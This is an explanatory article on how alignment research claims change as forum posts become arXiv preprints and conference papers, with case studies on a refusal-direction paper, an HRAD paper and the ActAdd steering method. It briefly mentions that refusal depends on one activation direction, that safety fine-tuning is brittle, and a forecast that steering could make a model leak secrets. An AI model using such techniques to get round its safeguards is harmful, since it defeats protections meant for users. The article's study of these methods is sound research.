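# How claims change when alignment forum posts become arXiv preprints and conference papers

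## From forum post to preprint to conference paper: the stages

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. A team often describes an experimental result first on LessWrong, a long-running forum with a strong interest in risks from AI, or on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work. Some weeks later the team uploads a longer account to arXiv, a free repository where scientists share papers without waiting for a journal. The team may then submit the work to a conference, since most leading machine learning papers are published at conferences rather than in journals.

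As a forum post becomes a preprint and then a conference paper, authors run further experiments, narrow a claim or cut a speculative passage, but the title tends to stay nearly the same. Two people who cite the same result may therefore have read different claims. To tell the versions apart, a reader needs to know who checked the text at each stage, what the authors could still change afterwards, and whether the older wording is still available.

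### Posts

A post is a research write-up that its authors publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum when they decide it is ready, without formal review. Colleagues may read a draft, and forum members comment once it is published, so a post can attract a lot of criticism, but all of it is voluntary and most comes after publication.

Authors can edit a forum post at any time, and visitors normally see the current wording. Careful authors add a dated note when they make a substantial change. If there is no note, a reader who needs the wording from a particular date has to look for an old copy, for instance in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores snapshots of web pages.

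### Preprints and their numbered versions

A preprint is a paper that its authors post on arXiv before peer review, or without it. Volunteer moderators look at each submission, but according to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, moderation "verifies material is appropriate and topical". Moderators leave readers to judge whether the data support the conclusion.

arXiv also requires endorsement, which sounds closer to a review than it is. Someone who submits to a subject category for the first time needs an established author in that field to vouch for them. The endorser should check that the paper suits the category, but arXiv does not expect the endorser to read it in detail or to confirm that it is correct. Until January 2026 an email address at a recognised university or research institution was enough for most newcomers. Since 21 January they have needed a personal endorsement as well, while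 people who have already posted in the same section have not. A team of beginners with one experienced co-author can presumably let that person do the uploading.

Unlike a forum, arXiv keeps a fixed record of each paper. According to its help page *Submission Version Availability*, each paper receives a permanent identifier, and every public replacement raises the version number by one (v1, v2, v3). Nobody may remove a version once it is public. Even a withdrawal only adds a version with no text to download and leaves the earlier ones in place. The paper's abstract page lists all versions with their dates and shows the newest by default. A citation can include the version number, but a citation without it leads to the newest text, which may not be the one the citing author read.

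arXiv asks authors to keep the submitted, revised, accepted and published texts of a work under a single identifier, even if the title and list of authors change. Authors who split a long paper replace it with one of the shorter ones, and authors who merge two papers replace one of them with the combined text, so versions with the same identifier can be quite different documents.

Authors cannot quietly change a paper once it is public, because arXiv would then be showing new text under an old date. *To replace an article*, another arXiv help page, gives this reason and allows exceptions only for details such as a journal reference. Corrections made before arXiv announces the paper leave no trace. For later corrections, arXiv asks authors to state in a comments field what they changed, and warns that readers will otherwise "assume the worst". Because arXiv only requests these comments and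 authors write their own, a comment such as "typos corrected" is weak evidence that the claims did not change. arXiv's daily emails also leave out revisions after v5, so readers who rely on them can miss a late correction.

### What arXiv will not take directly

Some kinds of post can't go straight to arXiv. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles, which survey existing literature, and position papers, which argue for a point of view, to pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. Authors must attach proof, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject papers without it. According to arXiv's notice, much of which the discussion site SoylentNews reprinted, neither type had ever been officially acceptable, but moderators used to let them in because they were rare and good. By 2025 arXiv was receiving hundreds of review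 articles a month, most of them "little more than annotated bibliographies", and language models had made them easy to produce.

Acceptance at a workshop does not seem to be enough. In a Hacker News thread about the change (dw64, 2025), a reader quoted arXiv's statement that workshop review is less rigorous than traditional peer review.

This rule covers two familiar kinds of alignment post, surveys of a research area and essays that argue for a research priority or a policy. These have to pass the conference or journal stage before the preprint stage, the reverse of the usual order. *Policies for specific content types* already lists research agendas, opinion pieces and very short notes among the material that arXiv does not typically accept. A post that reports new experiments can still go directly to arXiv once it has been written up as a self-contained paper.

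Even then, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month since 1 October 2026. It received 40,363 submissions that September, about twice as many as in September 2024. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, presented the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the rule by taking turns at uploading, and notes that arXiv's FAQ does not settle whether replacements count. If they do, authors will have a reason to save up their corrections, and a paper's version history will show its changes in less detail.

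arXiv can also suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked language model output, such as references to papers that do not exist, CERN Courier (2026) reported. After the suspension, arXiv will take each of their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

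### Workshops and conferences

A workshop paper is shorter than a full conference paper and is written for a one-day or two-day event attached to a conference. Reviewers check it more lightly, and authors often use it to present work in progress, which they may still send to a main conference. They can usually revise the text between acceptance and the event.

The submitted version goes to the conference, where several reviewers read it, normally without knowing who wrote it. They are mostly other researchers in the field, and often competitors for the same places. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a hostile essay about reviewing at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes some of the conditions. For 2025 the organisers required every submission to have at least one author who agreed to review. The following year ICML received more than 33,000 submissions.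 Some reviewers had accepted a rule against using language models, and when the organisers caught a number of them breaking it, they rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The essay concludes that the process is meaningless, which goes further than its evidence, since a tired reviewer can still ask for a missing comparison. But the scale is a good reason not to assume that somebody has reproduced a peer-reviewed result.

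After the reviews arrive, the authors write a rebuttal, a reply that often contains new experiments. Some conferences also let authors upload a revised paper during the discussion, while others allow changes only in the final version. Many run the process on OpenReview, a website that stores submissions, reviews and replies. When those pages are public, they are the best place to learn why a claim changed. Some conferences open them only for accepted papers.

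The conference version is the text in the published proceedings. Authors make their last edits between acceptance and a final deadline, and reviewers usually do not reread the paper, so the proceedings may contain sentences that no reviewer saw. Authors can also keep revising the preprint after the proceedings appear, in which case the arXiv version is newer than the peer-reviewed one.

### One project from April to December 2024

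A project on refusal in chat models, where a model declines a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, went through all of these stages in under eight months. The work came out of MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a mentorship programme that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced researchers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced their post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, as "a preview for our upcoming paper". The paper was their *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024).

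| Date in 2024 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 27 April | Post, with five authors |
| 22 May | Deadline for full papers at the NeurIPS conference |
| 17 June | arXiv v1 |
| 18 June | Authors add a dated note to the post, pointing to arXiv |
| 15 July | arXiv v2 |
| July | Workshop paper at ICML |
| 30 October | arXiv v3 |
| December | Conference version at NeurIPS, main track |

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) stopped accepting main-track submissions almost four weeks before v1 appeared on arXiv, so the reviewers' copy was older than any arXiv version. A reader therefore can't simply compare v1 with the conference paper to see what peer review changed.

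The author list also changed. The acknowledgments in the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* list Nina Rimsky and Daniel Paleka for conversations and review. Both are among the seven authors on v3 of the paper, where Rimsky appears as Panickssery. This is a common and proper way for a project to grow, but it means two of the post's early reviewers were no longer outsiders when the paper was finished.

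In the workshop paper, Arditi and colleagues described results on 13 popular open-source chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The abstract of v3 on arXiv gives the same figures in the same words. Arditi and colleagues kept the 13 models in the conference version, but its abstract in the proceedings, from the same autumn as v3, has an extra sentence in which they claim that their technique is simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. The v3 abstract page has neither that claim nor a comment describing what changed since v2. The papers themselves may differ less than their abstracts, because authors type the abstract into arXiv's form separately from the file they upload.

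### Activations, fine-tuning and baselines

Papers of this kind often refer to a model's parameters, activations and directions. A language model is a large network of simple calculations arranged in layers. When it processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment. Activations differ from one text to the next, whereas the parameters stay the same until someone trains the model further. Researchers read activations for signs of what a model is representing, and sometimes change them while the model is running to see how this affects its output. One can picture each list as a point in a space with very many dimensions. A "direction", as in the title of the refusal paper, is a line through that space along which the activations vary with some property of the text or of the model's behaviour.

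Fine-tuning is additional training of a model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers adjust the model's parameters by training it on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to teach a skill or a manner. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Fine-tuning alters the model itself, whereas a change to activations lasts only as long as somebody applies it.

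A baseline is a simpler or existing method that researchers run on the same test as their own. If a new technique for steering a model's tone succeeds on 70 per cent of prompts, and simply asking the model to change its tone succeeds on 68 per cent, the technique adds little on this test. Forum posts often present a method without a baseline, to show that it works at all, and conference reviewers very often ask for one. A claim to the state of the art, meaning that a method beats every published rival on a named test, depends on which baselines the researchers ran and how carefully they set them up.

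### Four questions for comparing versions

Readers can see how a claim has changed between two versions by comparing the headline claim in each, the evidence for it, the speculation around it, and the limits the authors acknowledge.

The main claim in the v3 abstract of the refusal paper is that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal in chat models, meaning that the behaviour depends on it. The evidence comes from experiments on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, which sets the scope of the claim. The abstract also makes two broader claims, that current safety fine-tuning is brittle and that understanding a model's internals can yield practical ways to control it. The experiments give some support to both, but these claims could lead a reader to think of models and methods that were not tested. The abstract states no limits beyond the number and size of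 the models.

Abstracts normally leave out limitations, so the comparison has to include the body of the text. Conference papers usually discuss limitations in a section near the end. On LessWrong, authors often begin with a line headed "epistemic status", where they say how sure they are and how much work went into the post. A doubt stated at the top of a post can therefore end up near the end of the paper.

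## What authors are told to change, and what the rewriting costs

A forum post can include a project's side results, puzzles and guesses. Authors who turn it into a paper have to decide which of these to keep, and some experienced researchers have published detailed advice on how to choose. The advice suggests which changes to look for when comparing a post with the later paper, though it can't show what any particular team did.

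### One to three claims

The guide closest to alignment work is Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Nanda studies the internal workings of neural networks, has supervised more than 20 papers and co-wrote the refusal paper. He describes a paper as one to three specific new claims that share a theme, with rigorous evidence for each and a reason to care about them. Because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences, he argues, authors should choose those sentences themselves. He tells them to compress the project into its claims before drafting, to accept that much of what they learned will go into an appendix or disappear, and to cut any passage if they can't say what would go wrong without it.

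He also distinguishes claims by their strength:

- An existence proof asserts that something happens in at least one case, and one trustworthy example is enough to support it.
- A systematic claim asserts that something is common across a wide range of contexts.
- A hedged claim asserts that there is tentative, suggestive or compelling evidence for something.
- A narrow claim might be that a method is the best one for two named situations and one stated goal.
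- A guarantee asserts that something is always true. Nanda has never seen a convincing one for neural networks.

Authors can change the strength of a claim without changing its subject, which is easy to miss when comparing versions. Suppose a team posts that its method changed a model's tone on a handful of prompts, and later writes in a paper that the method controls tone in language models. The team has moved from an existence proof to a systematic claim, which needs tests on other prompts and models. Nanda thinks stronger claims make more interesting papers, but he warns authors not to overclaim to get attention.

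Authors also have to say which part of the work is new. Nanda built one of his projects on a paper reporting that a network trained on the board game Othello kept an internal model of the board. The evidence came from non-linear probes, small additional networks that learn to read information out of activations. Nanda showed that simpler, linear probes could find the model too, and had to be careful to claim only that. In the refusal project, it was already known that a direction can represent a concept, so the team had to explain why refusal was an important case and why their results were more convincing than earlier attempts.

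### Evidence, baselines and limitations

Nanda asks authors to assume they have made a mistake and spend a good part of their time looking for it. If possible, they should repeat the key experiments in a different way before they start writing. He wants them to check at least three quarters of the experiments they intend to mention, because he thinks many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading".

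He considers baselines crucial and thinks authors neglect them especially often in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Authors also tend to put more effort into their own method than into the less interesting baseline, so he tells them to tune the baseline properly, which may only require a better prompt. For a method with several parts, he recommends an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part at a time and measure what changes. Without one, nobody can tell which part produced the results.

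Authors who quote striking examples should say how they picked them, and ideally add some chosen at random. They should also keep track of which results they predicted and which they explained afterwards. Even a correct prediction can mislead. In a project on small networks, Nanda worked out the algorithm he expected a network to use before he had the main evidence, and became very confident in it, but later research found a different explanation.

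Nanda would also distrust any p-value above 0.001 in exploratory work, though many fields accept anything below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. He cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings, in which 74 per cent of those with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28 per cent of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

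By the end of a project, authors usually know better which experiment would settle the question. Nanda suggests that they run it, with more models, larger samples and more varied data if they can. If a team has already published a post, the paper will then have broader evidence than the post did. He also wants a frank discussion of limitations, although he isn't sure whether it makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

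Some of Nanda's advice makes versions harder to compare. He tells the researchers he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project, then package it for a conference. If the packaging made the paper noticeably worse, they can undo it before uploading to arXiv. So when a passage appears only in the conference version, the authors may have written it just for reviewers and deliberately removed it. Nanda would put hunches, failed attempts and practical tips for people repeating the work in an appendix or an accompanying blog post, because the standard paper format leaves little room for them.

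### Where Carlini agrees and differs

Nicholas Carlini, who works on machine learning security, gives similar advice. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) allows a paper exactly one idea, supported by as many experiments and extensions as it needs. This differs little from Nanda's one to three claims, since Nanda also wants a single theme and thinks one well-supported claim can be enough for a paper. Both would cut results that don't serve the main point, however interesting. Carlini admits that reviewers sometimes make authors include an unrelated experiment, and advises them to bring the reader back to the main idea as soon as possible.

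Carlini also wants the "maximal" version of a paper, with no obvious improvement left undone. If a method plainly applies to another domain, the authors should try it there. He has spent several hours on extra work so he could write "usually" instead of "sometimes". On this view, authors who lack evidence for a strong claim should try to get it before they weaken the claim.

Carlini and Nanda disagree about hedging in the abstract. Carlini tells authors not to hedge there and to "just state the clean (but true) version" of the result, because everyone knows an abstract is only a few sentences long. Nanda also accepts that an abstract loses nuance, but he suggests using the last sentence or two to say how strong the evidence is, for example by calling the work a preliminary step.

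Nanda finds conclusions mostly useless and says authors can skip them. Carlini thinks authors should use them to explain why the result matters, and he often writes the best conclusion he can imagine before starting the research, to see whether the project is worth doing. A paper written his way could keep some of a post's broad interpretation in its conclusion.

Carlini starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. He abandons those that turn out to matter less than he hoped, and may publish what he has as a workshop paper or a blog post. So if a post never becomes a paper, its authors may simply have found something better to work on.

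Most of Carlini's award-winning papers were rejected at least once, one of them four times. He thinks reviewers first resist an unfamiliar idea, the authors then make the argument clearer and stronger, and the next reviewers see a better paper at a time when the idea seems less strange. This is plausible, but his sample is papers that won awards. Authors whose claims really were too broad could respond to rejection in the same way, and Carlini attributes much of his success to luck.

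### Whether to convert a post at all

Forum members have argued for years about whether rewriting posts for arXiv is worth doing. Supporters point out that Google Scholar lists arXiv papers and counts their citations, which brings in readers who never visit the forums. A preprint also makes it easier for outside researchers to cite the work and see who had the idea first. Even so, supporters think most posts should stay on the forum, and that arXiv suits research contributions meant for a wider audience.

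One forum member reported showing posts to machine learning researchers, who found too little code and mathematics to judge whether the claims were even wrong. This is a stronger reason to rewrite posts than improving their search rankings, because uploading the same text to arXiv would not have made the claims easier to judge.

Opponents of publishing reply that forums already review work, and do it better. A researcher who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong argued that waiting for journal reviewers slows the exchange of ideas enormously, and that experts discuss journal articles in private while forum discussion is public. Others worry that preparing a conference paper could halve the rest of a researcher's output. Supporters of publishing answer that forum authors can easily believe they are making progress when outside reviewers would recognise the idea as a duplicate of existing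 work. Both sides could be right, because commenters who share an author's background will quickly find a weak step in the argument but may have missed the same literature.

Authors who upload a preprint without sending it to a conference gain the search listing and the citations and avoid the work of formal review, but they lose the reviewers' comments. arXiv can also reject the preprint. Nanda printed his post on grokking, in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples, to a PDF and submitted it. arXiv rejected it and gave "Blog post" as the reason. He had been paying someone about $200 to typeset the post, and when he submitted a typeset version, arXiv rejected that too, without an explanation. Commenters had blamed the formatting for the first rejection, but that can't be the full explanation if the typeset version was also rejected.

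### What one conversion cost

Issa Rice and David Manheim kept an unusually good record of turning one forum post into a paper. Both were about highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers look for a theory of how a reasoning system can pursue goals while being part of the world it reasons about. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, posted in June 2020, Rice (riceissa, 2020) tried to work out what people disagreed about when they argued over the value of this research. In January 2022, Rice and Manheim (2022) set out the arguments again for a wider audience in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

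Rice guessed that he had spent less than 20 hours writing the post, not counting most of the reading and thinking, which he had done for another project. He logged 89 hours turning it into a paper, and Manheim estimated his own time at 20 to 60 hours. The conversion therefore took 109 to 149 hours, at least five times as long as writing the post.

Manheim thought that the extra writing, figures and citations had added substance, but that the time spent on making the style more scholarly and struggling with page margins and diagram software had not. Neither of them recorded how many hours went to useful and useless work, so the log shows how long a conversion took but not how much of that time an author could save with better tools.

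| | Post, 2020 | Paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for HRAD | Three possible "worlds" | Four "cases" |
| The modest argument that HRAD is useful but not the top priority | Rice sets it aside | The first case, "incidental utility" |
| Who holds each view | Rice's guesses in the first person, with quotations | Named people and citations, with the quotations on deconfusion in an appendix |
| What happens if researchers stay confused about agency | They are "likely to screw up alignment" | There is "no hope" of aligning AI |
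| General objections | Mostly objections to particular arguments | Also doubts about AI risk, and the danger that HRAD speeds up AI |
| Ending | Steps for settling the disagreement, and a request for corrections | A case for pursuing several approaches |

Most of these changes fit the advice. Rice and Manheim added definitions, background and counterarguments, and removed the author's guesses from the headings, which a reader of the post had complained about. But they also made one claim stronger. In the post, riceissa wrote that HRAD's supporters thought alignment would probably fail without this work, while the paper says they thought it would be impossible. Both versions rely on mostly the same quotations, and only one, in which a MIRI researcher calls safety work "fairly hopeless" in the present state of confusion, comes close to the stronger wording. The post is therefore the safer source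 for what supporters believed.

The comments under the post are a small test of whether forums review well. They were quick and expert, and some shaped the paper. In the third of the post's worlds, MIRI's goal is a theory that can predict the behaviour of any agent. Rice doubted that MIRI held this view, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that he was working towards roughly that goal. In their paper, Rice and Manheim cite him as a supporter.

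Other comments had less effect. Vanessa Kosoy objected that such a theory was too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable, and she pointed to Rice's theorem, a computer science result named after a different Rice. The paper doesn't mention her objection, and its authors write that there seem to be no arguments in the literature against the prediction case in particular. They used a comment supporting the case from the same page as a source but overlooked hers.

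In the post, riceissa called a theory precise if people could build two or more further levels on top of it. Manheim objected that every added level loses accuracy, and said that a good theory lets its users calculate how much. After he became a co-author, the definition stayed almost word for word, although he and riceissa added a quotation about the unreliability of abstractions. Forum readers had found real problems, but nobody could make the authors answer them in the way a journal editor might have.

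It is hard to judge whether the work is worth the effort. Manheim had earlier helped turn a post by Scott Garrabrant into a paper about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. That took about 100 hours beyond the post and its discussion, and the paper received seven citations in its first year and 50 more after that. When Manheim compared the two papers, Google had not yet found any citations of the HRAD paper. He attributed this to its less technical subject and still thought it valuable as a reference. One safety researcher had advised forum authors not to put anything on arXiv that took less than 300 hours, and the HRAD paper probably took far less unless the earlier reading counts. Moderators might also reject it today under arXiv's 2025 rule on surveys and position papers.

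### Changes to look for

Authors who follow Nanda and Carlini will first cut side results, unexplained observations and general speculation. They will probably narrow a wide-ranging post to one theme or divide it between several papers. Practical advice and accounts of failure will probably be easier to find in the post or an appendix than in the paper's main text.

The papers should contain more baselines, ablations and related work than the posts, and the authors should have tested more models. Authors who run a strong baseline may have to give up the claim that their method is the best. If the new experiments go well, they can justifiably make the headline claim broader than it was in the post. Broadening it without new evidence would go against both writers' advice.

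The paper will probably discuss limitations at greater length than the post, although its abstract may sound more confident than the post or the paper's own discussion. Some claims will be missing from the paper. Authors may drop a claim because it failed a later check or because there was no room for it, and unless they say which, readers should not treat its absence as a retraction.

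## Activation addition: a state-of-the-art claim made and withdrawn

Activation addition, or ActAdd, is a technique for changing what a language model writes by altering its activations while it runs. Alex Turner and four colleagues introduced it in a May 2023 forum post, with results for a single small model. By June 2024, in the fourth arXiv version of the resulting paper, they claimed state-of-the-art results on two tasks. They later withdrew the claim in a text written for a conference, but it remains in the arXiv paper.

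### How the method works

*Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method as an algorithm. It is a page on the website of Gavin Leech, who joined the project when it became a paper, and it contains the text written for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

GPT-2-XL, the model used in the post, has 48 layers, and at each of them every token (a word or word fragment) has a list of 1,600 activations. ActAdd changes some of the lists at one layer:

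1. The user picks two short prompts that differ in the property they want, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. The model processes each prompt, and the user records the activations going into a chosen layer.
3. The user subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The result is the steering vector.
4. The user multiplies the vector by a number, the injection coefficient, which sets how strongly it will act.
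5. The model processes the text to be continued as far as the chosen layer. The user adds the scaled vector to the activations of the first few tokens, and the model carries on as usual.

If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two prompts, h the activations for the text and c the coefficient, the model continues from h + c(h₊ − h₋). The post illustrated the arithmetic with an imaginary model that has one activation per token. In its example, "wedding" has the value 36, and the token "I" in the text being steered has the value 20. The value of "I" becomes 56 with a coefficient of 1 and 92 with a coefficient of 2.

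Subtracting removes whatever the two prompts have in common. For instance, GPT-2 puts the same marker at the start of every text, so the difference at that position is exactly zero. The hope was that what remained would be mostly the difference between love and hate.

Computing a vector takes two short runs of the model. Earlier researchers had also steered GPT-2 with vectors, but they found each one by optimisation, adjusting it many times until the model produced the right output. With ActAdd, users can try an idea in minutes. They still have to find a layer and a coefficient that work, and they need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell online access to a model don't normally provide.

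### The post

The post opened with the prompt "I hate you because". GPT-2-XL continued it with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with a declaration of love. Turner's team also showed that an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector produced abuse. With a vector built from a conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks, the model wrote that Barack Obama was born in a secret CIA prison. A vector made from the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" was less precise. In three steered completions, the model directed visitors to the Vatican, Florence and the French Quarter of New Orleans.

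The authors explained that most samples were the best of three attempts, but that the opening one was the best of thirty because they wanted a striking change of mood without swearing. The same completion appears in the introduction to the ICLR text, without the explanation beside it.

They also published their failures. They spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French, and the best known attempt, "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is", made it write in English about an animal called an "appelle". An instruction to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase produced gibberish. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 broke the model's grammar, while an anger vector with a coefficient of 2,000 left it intact, and they said they didn't know why.

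They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They asked GPT-4 to write about trends in the wedding industry and in shipping, then compared GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence with and without a "weddings" vector. Adding the vector between layers 10 and 17 lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences and did not raise it on the shipping ones. They concluded that the vector made the model more inclined to discuss weddings without damaging its general abilities, though they admitted that the larger coefficients used for some of their more dramatic samples probably did damage those abilities.

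In a further test they compared the vector with a prompt, by simply putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence:

| | Perplexity on wedding sentences | Perplexity on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 12.5% lower | 0.6% lower |
| The word "weddings" as a prompt | 11.0% lower | 13.2% higher |

The vector looks much better than the prompt, but the authors pointed out that nobody who knew how to write prompts would use that one. They ran the test to find out whether the vector acts like an extra word, and it doesn't. The post left open whether steering is better than a sensible prompt.

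The boldest idea in the post was the team's suspicion that activation additions could adjust the goals a language model pursues. They had previously added vectors to a small network trained to find cheese in a maze, and could make it ignore the cheese or head for the top right corner. Turner thought it 65 per cent likely that a competent team could, within eight months, find a vector that made a model give away secrets it had been told to keep. He also allowed that the technique might produce only "cute but relatively unimportant stylistic modifications".

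In Neel Nanda's terms, most of the post is an existence proof. Its samples and measurements show that simple vectors can change what GPT-2-XL writes about, though the published failures show that this often doesn't work. The evidence about goals came from the maze network, a much smaller and very different system.

### What readers of the post changed

One of the first readers to respond on the Alignment Forum called the post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen, and said it had lowered their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. On 25 May the same reader added that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chat models on people's ratings, was more impressive for what it could make systems do. The forum's moderators featured the post but said they were very uncertain how useful the idea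 would be.

That reader also objected to the name. The team had been calling the technique "algebraic value editing", and the reader thought it pretentious to claim to edit a model's values when nobody knows what those are. Turner replied that he had phased the name out for that reason, although it survived in the code repository and in some prediction markets about the results. So the team narrowed this claim before any conference reviewer could have seen it.

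Other readers pressed the team on earlier research. One thought *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* deserved more attention. That paper fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, which gives a vector that can be added to or subtracted from the model's parameters. Turner replied that this method changes parameters, not activations, and needs fine-tuning, but the team added a comparison to the post's related work section. Another reader wondered whether subtracting a "violence" vector would work better than an earlier project that had tried to train a model never to describe injuries. Someone pointed out that the task arithmetic paper already had results on toxic text. Reducing toxicity later became one of the two tasks on which the team claimed the state of the art.

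Readers also ran experiments. One split translated sentences into fragments, built prompts that began in English and ended in French, and added 56 vectors made from those prompts to a smaller GPT-2 model. The output shifted into text that looked like French. A coauthor reproduced the effect in GPT-2-XL and called it very promising, but noted that neither model could write coherent French even without steering. The French failure was therefore at least as much evidence about GPT-2 as about the method.

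Another reader questioned the post's advice to subtract an opposite prompt, which it gave because adding "Love" alone had worked badly. He compared the two approaches in a blind test on himself. He judged "Love" alone more loving 15 times and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving 12 times, and found each more coherent 13 times. An author replied that the team's evidence for pairing came from early tests on other prompts, and that he had no experiment to cite. The reader's test was tiny and he was the only judge, so it doesn't show that pairing is useless. But the paper's algorithm is built on pairs, and the exchange shows how little evidence there was for them at first.

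Several people asked why the work wasn't on arXiv. A Google DeepMind reading group had been discussing the post and was confused by its absence. The team replied that an arXiv version was coming and that they were working with Leech to publish the results as a conference paper.

### The first preprint

*Activation Addition* reached arXiv in August 2023. It now had six authors, including Turner, Thiergart and Leech. Leech wrote the main text, based on the post, and his website records 190 hours of work on the project. Issa Rice and David Manheim together had needed 109 to 149 hours to convert their post, and they had no experiments to run.

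In the forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, the team described the preprint as a full write-up of the GPT-2 work with a few systematic tests. They said they had changed the name because the old one assumed too much. They also called the method "unusual" because it needed neither training data nor gradient descent, the standard optimisation procedure for neural networks. In the earlier post, they had made the stronger and more specific claim that they were the first to steer a language model by adding vectors they had not found by optimisation.

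The new tests used two public collections of text. The first was OpenWebText, a large sample of web pages similar to those GPT-2 learned from. The authors sorted documents by how often they mentioned weddings and measured how a wedding vector changed perplexity. The vector lowered perplexity by about 4 per cent in documents where about 3 per cent of the words were wedding words, and had almost no effect in documents that didn't mention weddings. As one would expect, this improvement is smaller than the 12.5 per cent in the post, which used essays written to be about weddings rather than ordinary web pages.

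The team also counted how often the model brought up weddings. It did so in more than 90 per cent of completions with the vector added at layer 6, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

The second collection was ConceptNet, a set of simple factual sentences, each missing a word, such as one about what a salad spinner removes. The right answer was among the model's most likely guesses almost equally often with and without the vector. The authors said this made them more confident that ActAdd preserved the model's abilities. The test supports this for factual recall on subjects unrelated to the vector, but it doesn't measure writing quality, which later became the method's main weakness.

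### More models and a larger claim

Version 3 of "Activation Addition" added more models. The versions before the ICLR text used Llama-1 (13 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), OPT (6.7 billion) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion). LLaMA-3 came out in April 2024, so the earliest versions can't have included it. The added models widened the scope of the basic claim, which is the kind of change that Nanda and Nicholas Carlini recommend.

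The authors claimed the state of the art in v4 (June 2024). They kept the claim in v5 (October 2024) and changed the paper's title to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. According to its abstract, ActAdd achieved the state of the art in shifting text from negative to positive sentiment and in detoxification (making a model's output less abusive). The seventh author, Juan Vazquez, ran experiments on LLaMA-3, OPT and GPT-2.

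For the detoxification test the authors drew 1,000 items from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead models into abusive text. An automated service, the Perspective API, gave each completion a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The authors also measured disfluency, the perplexity of the completions, and lower is better for both. In v5 they reported:

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Disfluency |
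|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | OPT | .134 | 8.9 |
| No steering | LLaMA-3 | .114 | 6.3 |
| ActAdd | OPT | .112 | 13.8 |
| ActAdd | LLaMA-3 | .108 | 6.7 |
| Prompting | OPT | .200 | 54.3 |
| FUDGE | OPT | .128 | 22.1 |
| PREADD-S | OPT | .134 | 51.7 |
| PREADD-D | OPT | .122 | 56.6 |
| Air-Decoding | not stated | .185 | 48.3 |

The methods in the last four rows intervene when a model chooses its next word. FUDGE uses a small extra model to predict whether the finished sentence will have the desired attribute. PREADD compares the model's predictions with and without an added prompt and exaggerates or reverses the difference.

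On OPT, ActAdd lowered toxicity from .134 to .112, or 16 per cent, which was 8 per cent below the score of PREADD-D, the best rival. It also produced much more fluent text than PREADD. The claim looks reasonable on these figures, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The paper took the results for the rival methods from two earlier papers instead of running them. The prompting baseline made the model more toxic than it was with no intervention. LLaMA-3 without steering was less toxic than OPT with any of the rival methods, and ActAdd reduced LLaMA-3's toxicity by only 5 per cent.

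There was also a much stronger rival method that Turner's team left out. Its developers had reported a toxicity of .043, less than half ActAdd's. Turner's team said that they couldn't reproduce the result and that a disfluency of 54.6 was too high for practical use. The first is a good reason to omit the method, but the second is odd because PREADD-D stayed in the table with a disfluency of 56.6.

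The claim about sentiment was weaker. The task was to continue a film review so that its sentiment changed, and success was the proportion of completions that a classifier judged to have changed. From negative to positive, ActAdd succeeded 67 per cent of the time on LLaMA-3, and PREADD succeeded 62 per cent of the time on OPT. On OPT, the only model with results for both methods, ActAdd succeeded 56 per cent of the time. Its completions there were far more fluent than PREADD's, but the claim was about changing sentiment, and PREADD did that more often. ActAdd had the higher overall figure only because the authors had also run it on LLaMA-3, a newer model.

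In the positive-to-negative direction, the authors wrote that the only method to outperform ActAdd did so with a large loss of fluency. Their table shows two methods that outperformed it. PREADD fits the description, with a success rate of 63 per cent and a disfluency of 68.4. FUDGE was nearly as fluent as ActAdd, with a disfluency of 25.1 against 24.2, and succeeded 53 per cent of the time against ActAdd's 43, although FUDGE's completions were somewhat less relevant to the reviews.

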